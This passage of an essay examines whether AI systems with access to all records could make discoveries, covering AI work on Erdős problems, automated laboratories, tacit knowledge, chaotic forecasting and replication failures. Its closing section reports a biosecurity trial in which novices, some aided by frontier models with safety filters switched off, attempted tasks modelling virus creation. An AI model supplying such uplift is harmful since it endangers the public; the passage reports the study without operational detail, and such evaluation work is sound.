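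The economist Tyler Cowen joked in 2023 that the models had probably made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 he thought this was less clear, and Patel said he had received no good answers.

*LLM Daydreaming*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, suggests two reasons why language models had not yet produced a breakthrough. The models are frozen after training, so they can't learn from their own failed attempts. They also do nothing between questions, whereas a person's mind wanders and occasionally connects things that seemed unrelated. The essay proposes a program that repeatedly picks two random facts, asks a model for a connection, has a second model judge the result, and stores the few good ones. The program can then combine these new ideas with other facts.

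Such daydreaming might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run, according to the essay's guess, and an exhaustive version would cost far more. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs. Checking each pair once, with 1,000 tokens of thought, would take 500 trillion tokens, more than the whole usable stock of human text by Epoch AI's central estimate. If the judging model wrongly approved one pair in a thousand, it would leave 500 million bad ideas to sort out. A daydreaming model would therefore need to be very good at choosing which pairs to think about, a skill that is much of what people mean by insight.

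Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thought the problem was attitude more than effort. According to Slashdot, he described the models as "overly compliant helpers" that fill in the blanks between known facts. He wanted AI that challenges its training data and asks unexpected questions. But Swanson's discovery was worth having, even though it also filled a blank between known facts.

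Mathematics has since provided some evidence for Cowen's joke. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, experimented with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in late 2025. They found that it made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, but did better when they made the problem sound easier than it was. This suggests that the model already had some of the ability it seemed to lack.

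### Finding old answers to open problems

The problems came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand of them before he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website and marks each as open or solved. "Open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and this caused much confusion.

GPT-5 found published papers that already solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, had listed them as open because he didn't know about the papers. The model recognised that an old paper, perhaps in different terms and notation, answered the question. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced this as GPT-5 finding solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called the announcement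 "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post.

Finding existing results is still useful. François Charton of the company AxiomMath told Physics World that language models had "proven their worth at literature search". But it can be hard to tell whether a result is newly discovered or was found in the literature. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model alone, number 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had dealt with it himself in a 1977 paper.

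In January 2026, Barreto and Price solved Erdős problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. A second AI system, Aristotle, confirmed the logic of the proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum member who was very good at finding earlier solutions searched for one without success. It acknowledges that nobody can prove that no earlier solution exists, so "new" here means that a determined search found nothing.

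Most reports combine new solutions with forgotten ones found in the literature. Google DeepMind tested 700 problems listed as open and reported thirteen successes. Quanta Magazine counts four of these as new solutions and nine as forgotten ones, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five and eight. The paper also summarises a community register of AI work on the problems. The register lists about 25 cases in which people found comparable published work only after the AI had produced its answer, nearly 40 in which the AI built on literature already known to be relevant, and about 80 literature searches. By these counts, existing literature contributed a large share of the results.

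### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved a problem that no earlier paper had answered. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid, each inner point has four neighbours at distance 1. It has sixteen at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those sixteen neighbours at distance 1.

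Larger grids allow numbers with more such sums, but the gain grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so the number of pairs would be at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed ε above zero.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked the proof, simplified it and looked at where its ideas came from. In their simplified version, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits for the factor n^ε to reach 2. Any positive ε is enough to disprove the conjecture, and mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

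The grid is also a number system, in which each point (a, b) stands for the complex number a + bi. Mathematicians know many larger systems of this kind, so an obvious idea is to replace the grid with one of them. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, showed that every fixed system gives the same bound Erdős found, with no sign that the choice of system matters, which would have discouraged anyone who tried this. The model instead used an endless sequence of larger and larger systems, while keeping other quantities fixed. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself and considered this approach, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

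Most parts of the proof came from existing records. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build suitable sequences of number systems, and the key counting step resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh used for another purpose. Alon and colleagues identify the main novelty as two lemmas that connect these tools to points in a plane. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the group, complained that the model's paper did not properly cite the closely related work.

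This looks like Swanson's method applied to mathematics, but the model also had to carry out a long and delicate argument to make the connection work, and people could then check the result without a trial. Arul Shankar, who read the model's recorded reasoning, thought it showed that such systems can have "original ingenious ideas". People still chose the problem, checked the answer and improved the proof.

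Wood believed that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample without the model, in about the time they spent studying the model's, if anyone had asked them to look for one. But nobody had a reason to bring such a group together. Bloom explained that a mathematician would have needed to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed, expect larger number systems to help, and know a difficult part of number theory. A machine that has read everything and can spend a week on an attempt that may fail is more likely than a mathematician to meet all of those conditions.

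Tim Gowers suggested a way to measure how hard such a discovery is. Count the bits in the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. With k bits of hints and a time t to fill in the rest, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t,

because without the hints, the expert could try every possible series. Ten bits mean about a thousand series to try, and thirty bits mean about a billion. "Look for a counterexample" might take only one bit. Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needed fairly few hints, and that the proof of a related Erdős conjecture by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would have needed many more. Machines might then be far ahead on problems where a short but unlikely series of steps leads to the answer, without being ahead everywhere. He didn't expect this to last, and bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could explain away as easier than they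 had looked.

Some of that may already have happened. On August 1, OpenAI announced ten more results from its Astra model, including solutions to three Erdős problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) described a more controlled test on 68 open problems that Bloom had chosen for their importance and difficulty. Each model had a collection of mathematics papers but no internet access, and could spend $300 and 72 hours on each problem. It had to write its solution in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models, including two from Anthropic, solved none.

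With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of more than $220,000. Three of the solutions were proofs and two were counterexamples, so the model can do more than find counterexamples, which Gowers found less alarming. A further 172 attempts on the other problems all failed. Some of these failures may be due more to the difficulty of translating a proof into Lean than to a lack of ideas. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

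Epoch's test also shows that the reasoning was new. Nobody knew a solution to any of these problems in August 2026, so the model can't have reproduced one from its training data. It still learned its techniques from human papers, and people supplied the questions.

### AI discoveries in biology

In February 2025, Google presented its AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Its best-known test came from José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London, who study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells. The shells need tails to enter a cell, and it was hard to explain why the same pieces of DNA turn up in many different species of bacteria. After years of work, the team had found that the DNA can pick up tails from different viruses, and that each kind of tail lets it enter different species. They hadn't published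 this when the co-scientist ranked the same explanation first after about two days.

New Scientist later reported that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same team, which described how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The team had assumed at the time that the viruses had to be infecting the same cell. Penadés said that everything the system needed was already in print, but in separate pieces. The system combined them and either discarded the team's assumption or did not take it into account. Researchers had worded the question in a way that pointed towards a fruitful answer, and only their experiments showed that the top-ranked hypothesis was right.

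Credit would be harder to divide if researchers gave a model their own unpublished results and it then helped them make a discovery. Part of the discovery would have come from people, though the model might still have added something important. Outsiders can't judge the model's contribution unless they know what it was given and what it then worked out, and a laboratory still has to confirm any biological finding.

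### Asking a model from the past

A cleaner test would be to train a model only on text written before a discovery and see whether it can make the discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on everything up to 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a review of historically limited models, reports that telling a modern model to forget what happened after a certain date doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. Researchers therefore have to train a new model on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They want to find out whether such models can arrive at later inventions and ideas, such as those in Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Turing's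 1936 paper on computing machines.

Researchers have tested an AI model that has no knowledge of digital computers. They haven't reported any discovery of new knowledge from existing records. Their closest result is that the model can write a few very simple computer programs after seeing examples. Given a program that shifts each letter of a message five places along the alphabet, it wrote the program that shifts the letters back by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Its other correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

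Later knowledge can also easily get into the training data. A library may list a modern reprint under the original publication date, or an old book may have a new introduction. Talkie can give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by testing whether models can recall events from after their cutoff dates, using 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. A leak could make a model appear to have worked out Einstein's ideas independently when it had only read about them.

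A failure to discover relativity would also be hard to interpret. Talkie's training text is less than 1% of the 36 trillion tokens used to train a large modern model, and scanning errors make that text less useful. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They think their collection could grow to well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT, but that model might still fail to discover relativity simply because it wasn't very good at physics.

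The question can also give away part of the answer. Someone who asks a 1911 model whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time has supplied most of the hints, in Gowers's sense. Even asking it to explain Mercury's orbit reveals which of many oddities matters. A fair test would present many unsolved puzzles from 1911, including some that had dull explanations, and require the model to choose among its own answers.

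The nearest thing to a success so far comes from mathematics. After OpenAI announced its unit distance result, researchers gave the same problem to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with internet access disabled. Their system carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next, partly compensating for the frozen memory that Gwern's essay describes. After fifteen rounds, it had produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's proof, according to *Stellar Colosseum* (2026). This suggests that more than one model could find the idea. But the researchers already knew that the problem had a solution AI could find, and the test is valid only if Gemini's training data contained no trace of the solution.

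Epoch's open problems avoid the leak because they are still unsolved when a model is tested, so its training text can't contain the answers. Researchers could avoid it in medicine by asking a model for untested treatments and recording its predictions before the trials begin. They would then have to wait for the results, as Swanson did.

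## What the records leave out

An AI system that proposes a treatment based on old papers still has to wait for a trial, because nobody has measured whether the treatment works. People also often know how to do things they have never written down, many published findings are wrong, and much of the future depends on details too small for anyone to have recorded. Greater intelligence could make up for some of these limitations much better than others.

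### Skills that nobody wrote down

According to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), the physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist stays upright by steering in the direction she is falling, and for a given lean, the radius of her curve must be four times as large if she doubles her speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

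Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, found the same problem in physics laboratories. In 1971 he studied how scientists learned to build a new device called the TEA laser, and he published the work in 1974, as he recalls in Fetz and Collins (2018). He found that no laboratory had built a working TEA laser from written accounts alone. Every team that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one, and advice from a middleman who hadn't built one was not enough.

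Collins described one of the missing details to Physics Today. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold a large, heavy capacitor close to the laser's top electrode. A person working only from the circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, making the wire to the electrode too long. A long wire resists sudden changes in current, so the laser would fail. The diagram correctly showed which parts to connect, but not how far apart to put them.

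This case is weaker evidence than it first appears for the limits of a system that has read everything. The missing advice was easy to write down once somebody knew that it mattered, and any electronics textbook explains the effect of a long wire. Such a system could have suspected the wire if it read very carefully, but it would also have suspected many other details and would have needed to experiment on a real laser to find out which one was at fault.

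Measuring the quality of sapphire depended on skills that took much longer to pass on. A crystal's quality factor, Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. At a Q of 100 million, a crystal vibrating 30,000 times a second takes about 18 minutes to lose 63% of its amplitude, and holding it slightly wrong can ruin the measurement. Russian scientists reported very high values for sapphire, which engineers were considering for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. American and British laboratories couldn't reproduce the results, and the two sides came to distrust each other, according to Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014). Western scientists succeeded only in the summer of 1999, about twenty years after the Russian measurements. Collins blames at least part of the delay on a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

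In a 2010 book, Collins argued that some tacit knowledge belongs to a whole society. Taber explains in a review of the book that people draw on this shared knowledge whenever they interpret a social situation, such as how frank to be with a colleague. Language models are a partial counterexample, since they have picked up a good deal of social convention from text without anyone listing the rules. But conventions keep changing, and a machine that only reads will learn of a change only after people start writing about it.

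Text is only one kind of record, and other kinds can capture some of what it leaves out. A video of a working TEA laser would have shown the capacitor on its frame. A patient viewer who compared videos of ten lasers that worked and ten that didn't might have spotted the difference without knowing any electronics. Sensors can also record forces and temperatures that a video misses, and a robot can practise a skill as a cyclist does. But a skill can only be recorded while somebody still has it. If the last person who knew a technique died in 1850, a machine would have to rediscover it.

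People who build laboratory robots also have to spell out what human technicians do without thinking, which has proved difficult. Jiang et al. (2026) argue that automated biology needs more than plausible written protocols, because quantities, equipment limits and experimental feedback all have to stay consistent from the plan to the physical run. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built AutoLabs, an AI system that turns a scientist's goal into instructions for a laboratory robot. The robot could fully carry out only two of five test experiments, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*.

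### Measurements that nobody has made

Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he quotes a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to several laboratories, and has a working nanodevice about two days later. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

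Kelly argued that no intelligence could work out how the human body works by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. He also argued that physicists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer could run a simulated cell very fast, but somebody would still have to compare the simulation with real cells, which grow at their own speed. Kelly expected a superhuman AI to speed up science, but he denied that the speed-up would be instant.

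Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a more detailed account in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested asking how much a task benefits from extra intelligence, much as economists ask how much a factory benefits from extra workers. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He listed five things that can limit the benefit:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals can't be hurried, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
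- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- **Human constraints.** New treatments need legal approval, and people are slow to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

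Amodei did not think superhuman AI would transform the world within days, but he thought it could still do a lot despite these limits. For instance, it might find a way to use cells in a dish for experiments that once needed live animals. He pictured AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, invents ways to measure things, and directs robots or people in the laboratory, and he thought people were wrong to see it only as a tool for analysing data.

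He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thought a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his reasons was that people could have made many of them earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

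In the 1980s, biologists had seen only the strangely repeated stretches of DNA now called CRISPR. They needed later experiments to find out that these helped bacteria fight viruses. More intelligent biologists might well have done the experiments sooner, but they would still have had to do them.

Intelligence probably saves the most time by improving the choice of experiments. Suppose a disease has 1,000 equally likely explanations and each experiment takes three weeks. A researcher who tests one explanation at a time will need about 500 experiments on average, or 29 years. A laboratory big enough to test all 1,000 at once would finish in three weeks. A better researcher, whose experiments each rule out half of the remaining explanations, would need only ten experiments, or 30 weeks. That is about fifty times as fast as testing them one at a time, even though each experiment still takes three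 weeks. Real experiments seldom divide the possibilities so evenly, and this method fails if the true explanation isn't on the list.

### What AlphaFold needed

Since protein folding was part of the scenario that Kelly mocked, AlphaFold is a good test of his argument. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes from the order of the amino acids, often about as accurately as an experiment. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

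AlphaFold learned from two kinds of records. One was the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971, which by then held about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured. At roughly $100,000 each, those measurements cost about $17 billion. The other was the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two parts of a protein chain touch, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so parts that change together are probably close together. A program can find this clue only by comparing many sequences.

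Kelly was right that thinking alone didn't solve the problem. DeepMind could train AlphaFold only because laboratories had spent half a century measuring protein structures. AlphaFold used 170,000 measured structures to predict more than a thousand times as many, without a new experiment for each. The people who made the measurements could not have predicted nearly as many themselves. The ratio somewhat overstates the achievement, because many of those proteins resemble ones that scientists had already measured, and some of the predictions are unreliable.

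Physics determines how a protein chain will fold, so in principle a computer could work out the shape from the behaviour of the atoms, but for most proteins that calculation is far too slow. AlphaFold avoids it by using patterns found in measured structures. Simulation can replace an experiment only where people know the relevant laws and have enough computing power, or where somebody has collected enough examples to train a model that predicts the result well.

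Few fields have an archive as large, accurate and uniform as the Protein Data Bank. Amodei, who once worked with large sets of protein measurements, recalls in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the data were noisy and didn't show which kind of cell a protein came from, where in the cell it was, or at what stage of the cell's life. Reading more can't recover details that nobody recorded. Knowing a protein's shape also doesn't show whether a drug that fits it will help a patient.

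### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Automated laboratories are a more direct answer to Kelly because they let a machine make its own measurements. A program chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the program uses the result to choose the next one. An early example, A-Lab, made 36 of the 57 new inorganic compounds it attempted in 2023, according to *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026).

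Chemists later disputed how many of A-Lab's products were really new, partly because its automatic analysis could mistake a known compound for a new one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, explains that a laboratory can't detect a failure that its instruments don't measure, however independently it works. For example, an automated search for stronger glue wouldn't rule out a poisonous one unless someone had set it up to test for poison.

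Some of these laboratories are very fast. PoLARIS, built by researchers at North Carolina State and Brown universities, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials shine more brightly, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. It averaged one experiment every six minutes, each with a new sample, a measurement and a revised recipe.

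OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to look for cheaper ways of making proteins outside living cells. OpenAI explains that the mixtures used to make these proteins have many interacting components, so intuition is a poor guide to the best one. Even ten ingredients, each at one of five concentrations, give almost ten million mixtures. The system tried more than 36,000 mixtures. It cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% and raised the amount of protein per litre by 27%, according to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

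Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory had set the earlier benchmark, called this "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The cost figure is for a single fluorescent protein that is easy to measure. The work took two months according to Scientific American and six according to R&D World, so it is hard to say how much time the system saved.

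In another project, OpenAI connected GPT-5.4 to Maria, an AI platform with its own chemistry laboratory built by the company Molecule.one, and asked it to improve an important type of reaction. It found an additive that raised the average yield of a reaction used to make some drugs from 16.6% to 25.2%, according to AI Brief's *OpenAI says GPT-5.4 helped improve a medicinal chemistry reaction* (2026). Molecule.one's co-founder Jastrzebski reports in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the project took three months from the first idea to a finished paper.

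A second Molecule.one project, begun on 2 October 2026 with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, shows more clearly what a system can miss by reading. Within three days, the system had proposed a way to remove one nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks of drugs. Maria then took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, which chemists adjusted. The robots started two days later, and Maria finished analysing the results six days after that, according to IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese news report.

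Almost all the experiments failed. Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients in nearly every mixture reacted badly with each other, which neither they nor the AI had foreseen. One experiment without that pair worked. The team replaced one of the two ingredients and changed some other conditions, and 37 of the next 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round, six out of seven did. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that the AI also misinterpreted some of the papers it cited.

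A better reader might have predicted the clash from published chemistry, so the failure doesn't prove that the records lacked the answer. But the experiment exposed a mistake that experts and a leading AI model had both missed, and the whole project took only a month, including the failed round. The human chemists were essential, though Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes the work as "near-autonomous".

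AI can also generate hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, researchers gave an AI system about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. The system combined these with new measurements to produce 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids. The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* reports that the team chose hypotheses about five amino acids for robots to test, and that people still did some of the physical work. One finding was that a substance called aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid.

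These projects all used small, quick experiments with results that a machine could measure. They support Amodei's picture of AI as a working scientist better than Kelly's gloomier one, at least for chemistry and cell biology. They provide much less evidence about medicine, where the important result may be whether patients are still alive in ten years.

### Why better data buys so little time in a chaotic system

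Experiments can't remove the limit on forecasting chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow until they change everything. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. After t days, an initial error e₀ has grown to

e = e₀ × 2^(t/2).

If the forecast is useful until the error reaches some limit E, it lasts for

t = 2 log₂(E/e₀) days.

Making the data ten times as accurate divides e₀ by ten, which adds 2 log₂10, or about 6.6, days. A thousandfold improvement adds about 20 days, and a millionfold improvement adds only about 40. Amodei makes the same point about three bodies moving under one another's gravity. He writes that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict their paths only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now.

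The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this formula suggests. Errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so each improvement in fine detail extends the forecast by less than the last. Past records also can't become more accurate. A superintelligence can combine old readings from different stations to estimate the weather between them, but it can't recover a gust that nobody measured.

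Old records are still very useful for forecasting weather. AI models trained on about forty years of them now rival the best conventional forecasts for the next ten days, and run much faster. Records are also good for estimating how often weather events happen. A machine with two centuries of temperatures might give an excellent estimate of the chance of a heatwave in London next July, but it couldn't predict whether 14 July will be hot.

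Markets are hard to predict for another reason, which is that people react to forecasts. If public records showed that a share would rise by 5% tomorrow, traders would buy it today and the price would rise at once. A machine with private records, such as company emails, could do much better for a while, although its own trades would move the price. There is also too little history to settle some basic questions. If yearly returns vary with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, then even a century of data leaves an uncertainty of about 1.6 points in the average return:

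16/√100 = 1.6.

Halving that uncertainty would take 400 years of data from a market that stayed much the same throughout, and no stock market has a record like that.

Records can give good odds about a person's life but seldom certainty. Suppose everything on file about a woman implies a 30% chance that she will change careers within five years. The best guess is that she won't, and it will be wrong for three in ten people like her, however intelligent the forecaster is. Her private messages might raise or lower the odds, especially if she is already applying for jobs. But they can't reveal a job offer she will get by chance next spring, and hearing the forecast might change her mind. A machine with access to every record could therefore predict many people's next week quite accurately but their next decade poorly.

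### How many published findings are false?

All of this assumes that the records are right, and many of them aren't. The newest large test is *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026), part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Department's research agency. It used new data to retest claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the most common standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction, 49.3% of the papers replicated.

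The effects were also much smaller than the original papers reported. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that another explains, so a typical finding went from explaining about 6% of the variation to about 1%.

The failures weren't mostly due to small replication studies, since the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But a failed replication doesn't prove a claim false, because the two studies may differ in some way that matters. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen ways of judging it. Other fields have had similar trouble. According to The New York Times (2026), fewer than half of the results from 50 cancer biology experiments held up.

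A superintelligence with access to every published paper could catch some errors with simple arithmetic. If 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, their average must be a whole number divided by 28. It could be 3.50 or 3.54 but not 3.51, so a paper that reports 3.51 contains a mistake. The superintelligence could run checks like this on every paper and compare every image in them with every other one.

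It could also repeat the original analyses if it had the data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers that SCORE examined. When the researchers had both the data and the computer code, they got at least roughly the same result 91% of the time. When they had to rebuild the data from public sources, they did so 38% of the time. The missing files may still exist on somebody's laptop, so a superintelligence with access to all records, not only public ones, could repeat many more of the analyses.

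Private records would help even more with results that nobody published. Suppose twenty teams look for an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a 5% chance of finding it by accident. On average, one team will succeed. If only that team publishes, the literature will contain one positive result and nothing against it. A machine that could read the other nineteen teams' notebooks would see the problem. Tyner and colleagues found signs of this selection in a sample of 200 papers, where about 90% of the claims were statistically significant.

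Cross-checking fails when the sources share a mistake. If ten laboratories study liver cells from the same supplier, and the cells come from a different organ, all ten papers may agree and be wrong. It also fails when the record contains no other evidence about a claim, as with a single traveller's account of a town that no longer exists. And a careful fraudster can make up data that pass every check.

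So far, machines have had mixed success at spotting weak findings. In SCORE, people predicted which claims would replicate with 76% to 78% accuracy, while none of three automated methods was consistently good at it. The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition and judged teams by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and a program that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

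In the first round, none of the ten teams scored below 0.25. In the second, after the organisers had released the first round's results for training, all fifteen teams did. The Center for Open Science reports that only eight of fifteen teams did so in the third round, which used 41 health claims, 46% of which replicated. Even so, 61% of the claims that the programs rated highest in that round replicated, compared with 29% of those they rated lowest. The Center wants scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on such predictions to evaluate research.

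People may still add something to these programs. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, 2026) tested prediction markets, in which participants bet on whether a claim will replicate. With a few exceptions, markets with both people and AI agents were at least as accurate as those with AI agents alone.

The teams in the competition had only a set of past replications and some information about each claim, much less than a superintelligence with access to everything would have. A machine that also had the raw data and the unpublished failures could probably do far better. But if a claim rests on one study and no other record bears on it, the machine would still have to collect new data, as Tyner and colleagues did.

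### When access to everything would matter most

These gaps suggest three conditions under which access to all records would be most valuable:

1. The existing data already imply the answer, so nobody has to make a new measurement to find it.
2. The data are scattered across so many places, subjects or languages that no person or team has put them together.
3. Somebody can check a proposed answer cheaply.

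Rare side effects of drugs are a good example. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient out of 50,000. A hospital that has given it to 5,000 people will probably see no cases, and a doctor who does see one will have no reason to blame the drug. But a million patients at 200 such hospitals should include about 20 cases. If only two would normally be expected, the pattern is obvious to anyone who can see all the records together. It is also easy to check against records from another country's hospitals, which will have treated patients with the same drug.

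Other problems don't meet one of these conditions. If no instrument has ever detected a certain particle, reading more papers won't reveal its mass. If all the evidence on a question fits in one small archive that historians have studied for a century, reading the rest of the world's records may add little. A proposed treatment for ageing may work and still take decades to test.

The cost of checking matters because most leads are wrong. Even the careful reader of medical papers in the earlier example produced about 110 leads for every good one. Finding a good lead therefore costs about $11,000 if each test costs $100, and over $1 billion if each lead needs a $10 million clinical trial. An automated laboratory that made each test ten times cheaper would let the same budget cover ten times as many leads.

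## Whether access to all records would make a superintelligence more dangerous

A system that can find a neglected treatment in scattered papers could use the same method to find a neglected way to hurt people. How much the records add to that danger depends on what the system could do without them. Good instructions let a weak system do things it could never have worked out on its own. A superintelligence might work out many of those instructions itself and so need the records less, but it would also learn more from each record it read.

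Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, assumes that knowledge and intelligence strengthen each other. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1. Control means the actions that a system is able and permitted to take. Its power to affect the world is then

IKC + KC + C.

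The first term in Luuk's formula covers what the system achieves through discovery, the second what it does by following known procedures, and the third, C, what it can do with control alone. Going from no knowledge to complete knowledge raises the total from C to 3C at full intelligence, but only to 2.1C at an intelligence of 0.1. In this formula, access to records therefore adds nearly twice as much for a superintelligence as for a weak system, and nothing for a system that can't act. Luuk offers the formula as a rough scheme and hasn't measured any of the terms. It also doesn't account for using intelligence to make up for missing records, which is probably easier in science than in dealing with particular people or institutions.

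### Dangerous technical knowledge

The best evidence on whether AI can pass on dangerous skills comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

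The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%) did. The difference was not statistically significant. Models may have helped with parts of the work. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

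The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit, even from the models it tested. So few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its main result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the best models could do.

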